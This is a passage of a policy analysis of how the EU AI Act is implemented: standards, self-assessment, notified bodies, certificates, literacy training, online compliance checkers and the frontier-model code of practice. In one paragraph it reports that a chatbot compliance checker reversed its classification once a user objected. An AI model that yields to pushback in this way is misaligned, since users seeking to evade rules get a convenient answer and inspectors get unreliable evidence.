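Supporters say that a legislature could never write the technical rules that engineers need or keep them up to date. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, calls technical standards "the cornerstone of EU AI compliance". A standard also gives every provider the same text to work from. Small firms stand to benefit most, because they cannot easily pay a law firm to interpret Article 9 and then argue the point with a regulator. Some groups that speak for the public agree. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, and it presents the standard as a stronger safeguard for consumers.

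How much a small firm gains from a standard depends on what the standard contains. The risk-management draft would spare the firm some legal argument, but the firm would still need a policy, a plan, a set of criteria, test reports and a file. It would also still have to decide for itself what risk is acceptable. A firm without specialists most needs help with that decision, and may well buy the answer from a consultant.

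Critics object that the committee presents political decisions as technical ones. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that defining bias or fairness is "not simply a technical matter", and that companies are using the committee to keep the rules weak. The committee's composition gives companies the opportunity and motive to do this, but it does not show that they succeeded. Showing that would require comparing successive drafts to see whose amendments survived, and the committee's working documents are confidential. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that industry's role in standard-setting, together with the wide discretion left to providers, could dilute the Act's constraints on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

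In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, predicted instead that neither the Act nor the standards would answer the hard legal and political questions behind the essential requirements. For Article 9, the draft has so far been consistent with that prediction. The committee has left each provider to judge how much discrimination is tolerable, rather than imposing its own view as many critics feared. Outsiders will have even less influence over the providers' judgments than over the committee's. The public could comment on a threshold in a harmonised standard, Parliament could formally object to it and the Court could interpret it, whereas nobody outside the company may read a threshold in its risk file until an authority asks to see it.

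## Conformity assessment and certificates

A high-risk AI system must be checked against Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act before it goes on sale. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit, the provider does this check itself, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which toys and electrical goods also carry in the EU. No outsider has to review the risk file first. The duties for these uses start only in December 2027, so this describes how the law is designed, not yet how it works in practice.

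### Who assesses which system

The Act's Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use. The European Commission's *Article 43* treats biometrics, such as face and emotion recognition, differently from the other seven. AI in products follows the procedure in the product's own safety law.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
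| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Any other biometric system | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

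Annex VI of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, has the provider check its own compliance. The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that the way it develops and monitors the system matches that documentation. None of these steps requires a new test of the system, although the testing under Article 9 should already have produced results. A software firm that has set itself an impact ratio of 0.8 for a CV-ranking tool also decides whether 0.8 was good enough.

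A bank that buys the tool will see a CE mark, which it could easily mistake for approval by an outside body. When a notified body has taken part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer who knows this can tell whether one was involved.

The law professor Langenbucher explains in *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) that lawmakers did not want to rush member states into building up notified bodies for AI, and relied on market surveillance after the sale as a counterweight. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Evidence on self-assessment will have to come largely from national authorities, because only they are entitled to read the files routinely.

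So far the Official Journal cites only the standard on quality management, so a provider of biometric systems could not yet apply harmonised standards to all the requirements and would need a notified body. Once the Journal cites the remaining standards, a provider that follows them in full may assess itself, which would make outside assessment optional in the only area of Annex III where it is now compulsory.

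Legal commentators cited by Langenbucher think that providers in the other seven areas may still hire a notified body voluntarily, but the 2026 amendment makes this doubtful in practice. The European Parliament and Council explain in the amendment's preamble that a notified body may assess only the types of system it is designated for, and biometrics is the only Annex III area on the list of types. A vendor of hiring software can buy a private audit, but may not find anyone able to issue an official certificate.

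The amendment confirms that manufacturers do not have to use a notified body just because they add a high-risk AI system to a product. If the law governing the product lets them rely on harmonised standards instead, they keep that option, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

### How ready the notified bodies are

It is unclear how many bodies have completed the designation process. A candidate must satisfy a national authority that it is competent, insured and independent of the providers it assesses, and the authority then notifies the Commission. The clearest signs of progress are in accreditation, a separate finding of competence. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that the Dutch accreditation council had temporarily accredited it to assess biometric systems. The same council accredited the testing company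 DEKRA, which calls itself the first laboratory to reach this stage. Accreditation alone does not entitle either company to issue certificates under the Act.

Langenbucher wrote that notified bodies were still being designated in May 2026, and that likely candidates included the public laboratory LNE in France and the TÜV testing companies in Germany. Some member states had been late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. Germany's law implementing the AI Act cleared the upper house only in July 2026. The association of the TÜV companies, TÜV-Verband, welcomed the law in its press release *KI-MIG* and called for the authorities to set up their supervision and notification procedures quickly.

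The 2026 amendment lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in them without a separate designation under the AI Act, if their independence and expertise were tested for their existing designation. They must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, and the preamble describes their interim power as lasting 18 months. The duties for AI in products begin in August 2028, about six months after that period ends. The interim power will help manufacturers who seek an early assessment, but many bodies will need the full designation when assessment becomes compulsory.

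### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Many companies will want something to show customers before the conformity assessment system is working, and they can already seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The standard covers matters such as who is responsible for AI in the company, how the company assesses the effects of its systems, and how it handles risk, bias and data quality. An accredited auditor can certify that the company's arrangements conform to it.

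The certificate attests that an organisation has processes for governing AI, not that any particular product is safe, accurate or fair. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, compare it with ISO 9001, the quality management standard, which does not specify what any product must do. The AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for each high-risk system, such as what it must log and what its documentation must contain. A company could therefore hold the certificate and still sell a hiring tool that lacks the logging the Act requires.

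ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives a company no presumption of conformity, even with Article 17, the duty closest to its subject. Langenbucher describes EN 18286, the European standard for that duty, as modelled on ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to the international standard has probably done some of the work already.

Sellers often present the certificate and the law together. The compliance firm Credo AI, for example, offers "policy packs" for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and two American frameworks. Selling both is not misleading, but a customer could easily conclude that certification under the standard leads to compliance with the Act. Researchers sometimes encourage the same impression. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard as offering "high-level guidance for compliance with the EU AI Act".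 That description is defensible if it means a useful starting point, but not when a sales page shortens it to "compliant".

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. The company was certified to both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security. Its products were not high-risk, but its leadership wanted to prepare for the AI Act anyway. The researchers extracted 14 requirements from the Act and asked the developers, in a workshop, how each related to their work. The developers found that some requirements matched what they already did or wanted to do for the product. They prioritized requirements that helped users or made development easier, and saw those that mainly served verification as "box-ticking exercises".

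So having a certificate had not made the staff see the point of proving their compliance to others. The finding comes from a single small company, and one of the two researchers was its AI governance officer, which gave him unusual access but also a stake in how the workshop went. Still, the company had someone whose job was to raise these questions, and he persuaded the developers to spend time on them. In the research on US employers, measures that made somebody responsible worked better than most others, so a management standard that leads a company to appoint such a person may do some good in the same way.

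### The PIP breast implants

A notified body should be a stronger safeguard than a voluntary certificate, but much depends on what it examines. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medically approved kind. EU law required an outside check, and PIP had hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on the implants. This is a clear case of decoupling, because PIP's actual production departed from the approved system on the point that mattered most to patients, the silicone in the implants.

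A German patient, Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for damages. She argued that it had never inspected the factory unannounced, and that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In February 2017, the EU Court of Justice held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The Court also said that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine whether they could claim compensation.

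National courts then disagreed about the same work that TÜV Rheinland had done under the same directive. Germany's Federal Court of Justice found that the company had done its duty and could rely on the documents PIP supplied. French courts found it liable in negligence for certifying the implants without enough care, which made compensation possible for thousands of women.

The German decision comes close to legal deference, because the court accepted an assessment based on the manufacturer's own documents. The court settled how little a notified body had to examine to do its job, but it did not treat the certificate as proof that the implants were safe, since by then they were known to be unsafe. Legislators have since required more scrutiny, including unannounced visits under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices.

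On paper, the AI Act also requires more than the old directive did. Annex VII gives notified bodies access to training and test data, and if they are dissatisfied with the provider's tests, they must run adequate tests of their own. It provides for periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones. As in the PIP case, a provider that falsified its data for the assessor might still pass, though an assessor who tests the system has a better chance of noticing than one who reads a quality manual. A dishonest vendor of hiring software would have an easier time, because no assessor would check the software before it was sold.

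People harmed by a certified AI system may face the same unpredictable legal outcomes as patients with PIP implants. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI providers as manufacturers, but it does not cover notified bodies. The AI Act requires private notified bodies to carry liability insurance without specifying whose claims it should cover, and Langenbucher thinks the insurance more likely protects the provider than the public.

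The TÜV-Verband has criticised the European Parliament's health committee over a planned reform of the medical device rules, warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Its members sell those checks, which is a reason for caution about the warning, though it may still be right.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells compliance software. The accusations against it mostly concern SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls. Many business customers in the United States demand these reports before they buy software. The accusations do not concern the AI Act, but they are relevant here because the market for SOC 2 reports is older and larger than the market for AI certificates and works in a similar way.

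*Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) was written in March 2026 on behalf of several customers of the platform Delve, by an anonymous author who claims to work for one of them. It alleges that the platform supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place and the same ten business risks for every client. A public "trust page" allegedly listed a full set of security measures before the client had done any work. The most serious allegation is that Delve itself wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, producing near-identical reports that audit firms signed without independent review. More than 99% of clients allegedly used one of two such firms over six months.

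Delve's accusers say it denied the allegations when customers asked about them, and blamed jealous competitors. The accusers had no reason to present that denial well. No court or regulator appears to have published findings on the allegations, so they remain unproven.

Reports can be similar without fraud, because start-ups often run on the same cloud services with much the same controls, and auditors everywhere reuse their wording. Identical test results, or conclusions written before the auditor saw any evidence, would be much harder to explain. The accusers published what they described as leaked reports, so outsiders can at least compare them.

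One of the more believable parts of the account is an admission against the author's interest. The author's company adopted Delve's standard policies knowing they were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. It also used the trust page to help close deals, and had bargained Delve's price down from $15,000 to $6,000 with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate included. If this is true, the company wanted a document that would satisfy its customers and had little interest in why it was so cheap. A regulator who wants honest certificates may have to worry about such buyers as much as about the auditors.

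### Whether reputation disciplines AI auditors

Economists and lawyers who study financial markets have a theory of why auditors paid by their clients might still be honest. They call the auditor a gatekeeper, a private party that can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate. A large audit firm has built its reputation over many clients, so it would be foolish to risk that reputation for one client's fee. The theory is known to fail if outsiders cannot tell when an auditor has done a bad job, if one client pays a large share of the fees, or if the auditor earns more from advising the client than from auditing it.

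Langenbucher applies the theory to AI and distinguishes established firms, specialist newcomers and publicly accredited notified bodies. Established audit and law firms have a reputation to lose, but they earned it in other work and often sell consulting to the companies they audit. The newcomers, such as ORCAA, BABL AI and Holistic AI, may know more about algorithms but have had little time to build a reputation. Some will work hard to earn one, but she argues that others may find it rational to attract clients with overly positive certificates. Notified bodies depend less on reputation, because a public authority checks their competence and independence before they start and supervises them afterwards.

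For reputation to keep auditors careful, somebody also has to notice their mistakes. Investors notice when a company collapses a year after its auditor approved the accounts, but a rejected job applicant has no comparable way of learning that an auditor passed a biased tool. Financial auditors also work with fairly settled concepts, whereas "fairness" in AI has several competing definitions, so an auditor accused of passing an unfair system can often reply that it used a different definition. In New York, an auditing firm could declare that hiring tools had "passed" even though most of the demographic data was missing, and no penalty for that has become public.

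A gatekeeper's power to refuse is also weak when the client does not need its approval. Under the AI Act, a hiring-software provider that dislikes an auditor's questions can find another auditor or do without one. A refusal keeps the product off the market only where the law requires a certificate.

There is only a little evidence of how this looks from inside companies. McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in their core business. Ten complained of having to put blind faith in third parties' compliance, and eleven said that people relied too much on good faith and assumptions. Only two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off, but both worked in IT infrastructure or security at very large companies, where contact with auditors is common. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks, so the numbers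 do not show how widespread these views are, but they do suggest that many people who depend on certificates already doubt them.

One remedy would be to make auditors strictly liable, so that they pay for harm even if they were careful. Langenbucher rejects this for now because the rules are too vague for an auditor to know what it would be liable for, and the public may assume that a certificate covers far more than the auditor examined. In her summary of the paper, she argues that auditors would respond with excessive and inefficient monitoring. She prefers accreditation and independence rules like those for notified bodies, and a committee inside the client company to deal with the auditor and translate between engineers and lawyers.

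### What a certificate can still tell a buyer

Certificates still have some value. A bank choosing between two hiring tools cannot inspect either vendor's development process, but an auditor who has spent a week with a vendor knows something about it. Preparing for an audit also produces records that help a company find its mistakes and defend itself in a liability case. Insurers may eventually require outside checks for the same reason.

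How much a buyer learns depends on how often careless companies fail. Suppose that a share *p* of vendors is careful, that careful vendors obtain a certificate with probability *a*, and careless ones with probability *b*. The share of certified vendors that are careful is then:

*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Let half of all vendors be careful and 90% of those obtain the certificate. If 10% of careless vendors obtain it too, 90% of certified vendors are careful, and the certificate is very informative. If 60% of careless vendors obtain it, the figure falls to 60%. If careless vendors succeed as often as careful ones, it is 50%, which the buyer knew before looking. (The numbers are invented.)

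An imperfect audit can therefore be useful, and a few bad certificates do not discredit the rest. The formula also shows why a perfect record is nothing to boast about. Delve's accusers say it assured a worried customer that it had never failed an audit. Even if true, this would only reassure the customer about getting a report. The report's readers would learn very little from it unless careless companies had never sought one.

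Buyers rarely know *b*, and auditors have little reason to tell them. Langenbucher proposes that AI auditors publish their testing methods and standards in aggregate, without naming clients, and issue a short certificate or score for each system. Her proposal does not include failure rates, but they would be easy to add. An auditor that had refused a fair number of certificates could then advertise its failure rate.

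## Consultants, training and compliance checkers for the AI Act

Many companies will use a consultant, a training course or a free online questionnaire long before they deal with an auditor. Vendors already have a market because the AI Act's duty to build employees' understanding of AI has applied since 2 February 2025, well ahead of the duties for high-risk systems. For this one duty, we can compare what the law required with what vendors sold.

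### How advisers describe the fines

The Act's highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and it applies only to banned practices such as social scoring. The maximum for breaching many other duties is €15 million or 3%. Seven articles written for companies in 2026, by consultants, vendors and newsletters, illustrate how advisers use these figures. The articles came from web searches, not a random sample, so they show what a worried manager could easily find but not how common each claim is.

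Four of them make the risk look larger or closer than it was. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI Act, controls will start from 2 August*, an article on the news site IrishDentist.ie, reports an analysis by the Italian AI start-up AIDAPT, which found that fewer than 20% of companies had begun training their staff in AI. The headline includes a warning of fines of up to €35 million, but a company cannot incur that fine by failing to train staff. First AI Movers (2026) told small firms that enforcement had begun in January 2026, then gave the date as 2 February in the next sentence. National authorities did not gain their powers until 2 August.

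Enterprise DNA's *EU AI Act Enforcement Is Live* (2026) includes the line "Fines Now Real" and moves quickly from fines for AI providers to a warning for any business that uses AI with people in the EU. The warning is partly fair, since some transparency duties also cover deployers. In May 2026, Tech Jack Solutions put a 74-day countdown next to the 3% fine, although it explained on the same page that the changes then under negotiation were not yet law.

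The other three are more measured. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the correct maximum fine for each of two new rules. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* has an alarming title but acknowledges that the Act sets no separate fine for breaching the training duty. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* calls the maximums "ceilings, not price tags".

None of the seven invented a fine, so they did better on this point than the American personnel journals of the 1980s and early 1990s, which greatly inflated the risk of wrongful-discharge suits. The distortion comes from attaching a real maximum fine to the wrong duty or date, and from leaving out how likely a company is to pay it.

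News outlets can spread the same distortion. *EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026* (Mills, 2026) drew on a report by the firm Vision Compliance to claim that 78% of enterprises were unprepared for the high-risk rules, which it said had just taken effect. Four weeks earlier, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) had reported that legislators had postponed those rules.

Enforcement so far has been modest. On 1 September, the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The requests covered safety, security and copyright, which mainly concern developers of general-purpose models. No fine under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026.

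The authorities also started with limited capacity. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Member states were due to name their national contact points by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 were on the Commission's list the following March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission acknowledged that effective enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources.

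After four months without a fine, an adviser has no record from which to estimate a company's chances of being fined. The lack of fines does not prove that the risk is small, since the French privacy regulator penalised Google and Meta over their cookie banners more than three years after the GDPR began to apply. Fear of fines is also not universal. Five of the 15 professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed worried that fines were too low or not effective enough.

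### What Article 4 required and what vendors sold

In its original form, Article 4 of the *EU AI Act* required providers and deployers to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them. Companies had to consider what these people already knew, how they would use the AI and whom it would affect. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks, but it does not define "sufficient". The law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2025) observed that the Act "gives little away" about what compliance would look like.

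The AI literacy duty applies well beyond the AI industry. In *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, the European Commission confirmed that the duty covers a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text. Those employees should at least know that such a system can produce convincing falsehoods.

The Commission asked for little paperwork. Companies could keep an internal record of their training or other measures, but they did not need a certificate, an AI officer or a governance board, and they did not have to measure what employees knew. The Commission did expect them to work out which AI systems they used, what risks those systems carried and what their staff still needed to learn, and to plan their measures accordingly. Just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

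The Commission also published examples of what companies were doing, but warned that copying one would not create a presumption of compliance. It thus declined to give these practices the kind of deference that American judges gave to grievance procedures.

Some vendors sold much more formal versions of the duty. Iternal's *EU AI Act Article 4* says that compliance "requires" completion records, assessments and an audit trail. It also concludes that the overwhelming majority of covered employees are not yet compliant, citing a figure that only 8% of managers have adequate AI skills. But the duty fell on companies, and a survey of managers' skills cannot show whether their employers had taken suitable measures.

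Compliance Kit's *What is AI Literacy (Article 4 EU AI Act)?* lists six items of "mandatory content" and attributes them to the Commission's guidance. Some, such as the risks of the systems in use, overlap with the Commission's minimum. Others, such as the Act's structure and its rules for classifying systems, are at most topics the Commission encouraged. The page describes two to four hours of basic training, with a quiz and a certificate, as the "industry standard". If enough companies buy such courses, the description may become true, much as personnel writers' advice about grievance procedures did.

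The courses are short and cheap. Projective Group offers a two-hour online course for €100, open to anyone, with a certificate of completion. Copilot Academy issues a "compliance certificate" to anyone who scores 80% on a 16-question exam. An introductory course may well give employees the general understanding that the Commission wanted. But it cannot cover the particular systems an employer uses unless someone adds that material, and a nurse using diagnostic software needs to know different things from a recruiter using software to rank CVs.

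Some advisers contradicted the sales pitch for certificates. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* quotes the Commission's answer on certificates and states that the law does not require one. A manager could have learned this for free by comparing two or three websites.

The people who explain the duty sometimes also sell training. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act Article 4 AI literacy*, a practice note for lawyers, introduces two people, who apparently wrote it, as the owners of an AI literacy training and consultancy business. The note discloses the connection, and people who teach a subject often know it well, but the two owners also benefit if lawyers read the duty strictly.

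Training inside companies can also drift from the law's purpose. According to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a paper by the think tank interface, employers' AI courses tend to focus on productivity. An employee who learns to write reports faster with a chatbot may be no better at noticing when it is wrong. This is a mild form of managerialization, because a duty meant partly to protect other people becomes a way to get more work done.

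### How the 2026 amendment changed the duty

In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the AI literacy duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Legislators kept a duty but weakened it. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the new text, which only requires companies to support the development of AI literacy.

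The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before national authorities could start enforcing Article 4. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) pointed out how late the change came. The courses sold until then addressed the original wording, which no authority ever had the chance to enforce.

The pressure for this change probably came from the companies that had complained about the burden, not from the training industry, which gains from a strict duty. Intermediaries can therefore have different interests from their clients, since a trainer wants the client to believe that the law demands a lot and the client would prefer a law that demands less.

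A generic course fits the amended duty better than it fitted the original, because a company no longer has to aim for a "sufficient" level. But its measures must still take account of what employees know, how they use the AI and whom it affects, so buying the same course for everyone could fail to meet the duty.

The Bundesnetzagentur confirms that Article 4 requires no standardised training, outside certification or AI officer. But it recommends recording the type, content and length of each measure and who took part, so that a company can prove its compliance at any time. The regulator also advises companies to evaluate regularly whether their training has met its objectives, which would be more informative than a record that mostly proves attendance. It is still unknown how much inspectors will ask for beyond the attendance list.

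### What compliance checkers check

Before buying advice, a company can describe its AI system to a free online checker and receive a report on its duties. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic study of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They found 45 candidates and selected 12, partly for their popularity and for being open to anyone. Software firms made many of the tools, and the European Commission made one.

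The researchers judged which articles of the Act each tool covered. They also wrote six test cases, including a CV-screening tool (high-risk), emotion recognition at work (banned) and a spam filter (minimal risk). They entered each case into the eight tools that use questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

Ten of the 12 tools covered the rules on whether a system is banned or high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the high-risk duties in Articles 9 to 15. The type of tool made a large difference:

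| Type of checker | Number | Banned or high-risk? (Articles 5 and 6) | High-risk duties (Articles 9 to 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire that adapts to the answers | 6 | All six | None |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | Both | One covers Articles 9 to 14 |
| Chatbot | 2 | Both | Both cover all seven |
| Tool that analyses documents or test results | 2 | Neither | One covers all seven, the other all but Article 12 |

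A user can easily answer a questionnaire about whether a product ranks job applicants, but a few clicks cannot establish whether the training data are sound or whether a recruiter could really overrule the ranking. The chatbots' coverage is less impressive than it looks, because they can mention any article on request, and what they cover may depend on how the user phrases the question.

Tao and colleagues caution that a classification tool may be doing all it promises to do. The TÜV Risk Navigator, for example, offers to classify a system's risk, which is enough for a user who wants only that. The problem arises if a provider mistakes the classification for a compliance check. Some tools' names encourage this mistake. Two of the six adaptive questionnaires that omit Articles 9 to 15, including the Commission's own, are called "EU AI Act Compliance Checker".

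The reports were also rather vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained at least one of 213 hedging cues, such as "may", compared with 13% to 23% in collections of scientific texts. The rate ranged from 34% for the TÜV tool to 92% for Statworx's AI Act Quick Check, with the Commission's checker at 83%. This measure probably exaggerates the vagueness, because the cues include conjunctions and legal duties often depend on conditions. The more useful criticism is that the reports often did not tell users which missing fact would settle the question.

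To measure how practical the reports were, the researchers looked at 220 sentences containing words such as "must", "should" or "need". Of these, 168 (76%) did not tell the user to do anything specific. One report, for example, told the user to follow the transparency obligations in Article 50 without explaining how. If statements of a duty also count as practical advice, the share of sentences without any falls to 15%. The reports mostly tell companies what their duties are, but not how to fulfil them. Several of the firms behind the checkers also sell consulting or compliance software, so a free report that leaves this out can bring in customers.

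Some tools got the law wrong. The TÜV tool classified any real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns police use in public places. A private company with a lawful system could continue only by answering inaccurately. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent, so a provider could obtain a lower risk class by leaving something out.

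One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was apparently correct, but a user who wanted to avoid the high-risk rules might have objected again. In another test, a chatbot misclassified a system when running on OpenAI's GPT-4o but classified it correctly on GPT-5. Both models are now old and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but if a checker's conclusion changes with each new model, it gives a company little reliable evidence to show an inspector.

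The study's researchers ran each case through each questionnaire only once. Two people coded the results through discussion and did not calculate how often they had initially agreed. One of them works for a large testing and certification company, and that industry both competes with free checkers and supplies one.

Nobody knows how much companies rely on these products. One checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, but many visitors may have been students, consultants or people who left after the first question. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance", which is plausible, but they did not study users and nobody has yet measured the effect. Vendors of literacy courses advertise prices and certificates, but there is no reliable count of companies that bought a course and did nothing else.

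Better tools might cover the missing duties. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want software to check AI systems automatically throughout their life cycle. Such software would need complete and current information about the system, and a way to verify what outside suppliers claim about their data. They argue that wrongly declaring a system compliant is an especially serious error, because nobody then fixes the system. They also reject a single compliance score, since developers could not tell from it which dataset was at fault or which duty was unmet.

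*Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) argues that AI can automate at least part of every compliance task in the Act, from technical documentation to AI literacy videos, and will push the cost of compliance close to zero. Ohm's definition of compliance costs excludes changes to products and behaviour, which are what protect people. If he is right, a careless provider could produce as polished a risk file as a careful one, and a regulator would have to test the system to tell them apart.

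### How one development team translated the Act

A company can also do the translating itself. At the certified start-up studied by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, the governance officer worked directly from the Act because existing guidance, including official checkers, gave little help to developers. The 90-minute workshop with eight team members took place in November 2025.

The clearest change concerned logging under Article 12, although the law did not require the start-up to make it. The developers already wanted better records, so they installed an open-source monitoring tool that helped with both error tracing and compliance. They had previously relied on customers' descriptions of what went wrong, which were often incomplete, but "now we can trace exactly what happened", one engineer said.

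Other requirements changed less. A review found that the product already adequately told users that they were dealing with AI, so the team only had to document this. The developers put technical documentation and formal risk management in a category called "Money Pit", meaning a lot of effort for little benefit. They looked for risks whenever they tested or reviewed code, but thought the formal process in Article 9 mainly served auditors. The team did plan to feed data from the new monitoring tool into the search for risks, which could make the formal process more useful to them.

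Unclear law caused part of the difficulty. The company built its products on other firms' models and could not easily tell what Article 10, on training data, required of it. The Commission was also supposed to provide a simplified documentation template for small firms but had not published it, so the team did not know whether to start writing its documentation or wait.

Several participants came to view regulation more favorably, and one now saw it "less like a necessary evil". Seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product improvements for time and money. The researchers followed the work for only eight weeks, which is too short to tell whether the new habits lasted.

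Larger companies may find it harder to bring the right people together. McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals, of whom ten described isolated departments or poor communication between departments, and 13 described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. When departments communicate poorly, a consultant's report can easily stay in the compliance department, unread by the engineers who could act on it.

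## The EU code of practice and outside reviews of frontier developers

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have had safety duties under the AI Act since August 2025, more than two years before the first providers of high-risk systems will have theirs. No harmonised standard covers these duties, so developers can follow a code of practice instead. Some have let outside reviewers examine their internal data, and these reviews provide early evidence of what happens when someone checks a frontier developer's account of its own risks.

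### From a duty to a set of documents

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of harm that could affect the whole EU, for example if a model helped terrorists make a biological weapon. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations may pose such a risk. It does not specify how developers should measure the risk or how much is acceptable.

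Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, answer the first question in some detail. Their chapter on safety and security contains ten commitments, which a developer works through roughly in this order:

| Step | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Set the rules in advance | A safety framework that defines tiers of risk and says what happens at each |
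| Identify risks | A list that always includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation |
| Analyse each risk | Results of model evaluations, and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | A reasoned decision based on the tiers, with a safety margin |
| Reduce the risk | A description of the safeguards and security measures |
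| Report | A model report for the EU's AI Office, normally before release, and reports of serious incidents within days |

The code resembles the draft standard for high-risk systems in that the developer defines the tiers and then judges whether its model has reached one. The AI Office is better placed than most regulators to question that judgment because it receives the framework and the model report without having to ask for them.

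The code is also stricter than the Act in places. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does relatively little to address the malicious use of AI agents, whereas the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence practice elsewhere.

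### Who wrote the code

The European Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The chairs for the safety chapter included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Their names appear on the cover, but the committee that drafts the technical standards does not publish its experts' affiliations.

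The Commission also hired outside organisations to help run the process, including the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. They helped organise a consultation with nearly a thousand participants, but the chairs remained responsible for the text. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl objected that the consultancies had commercial interests in the AI market. They also complained that the large developers had separate workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to speak. A consultancy that summarises thousands of comments can influence which ones the chairs notice, though nobody has shown that this happened.

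Civil society groups wanted firm duties and a broad list of risks. They protested when the third draft, in March 2025, made it optional for developers to consider risks such as large-scale discrimination. Companies wanted fewer and more flexible commitments. According to the European Commission, the third draft had 16 safety and security commitments. The final version has ten, partly because some were merged.

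Outside evaluation was one of the main points of dispute. The third draft called for independent outsiders to assess a model's systemic risks before release, including by running model evaluations. One lobbying submission that April asked the drafters merely to encourage outside assessment, and only if the model posed new risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them itself, and a qualified assessor was available. It also asked for less emphasis on giving outsiders deep access to the model.

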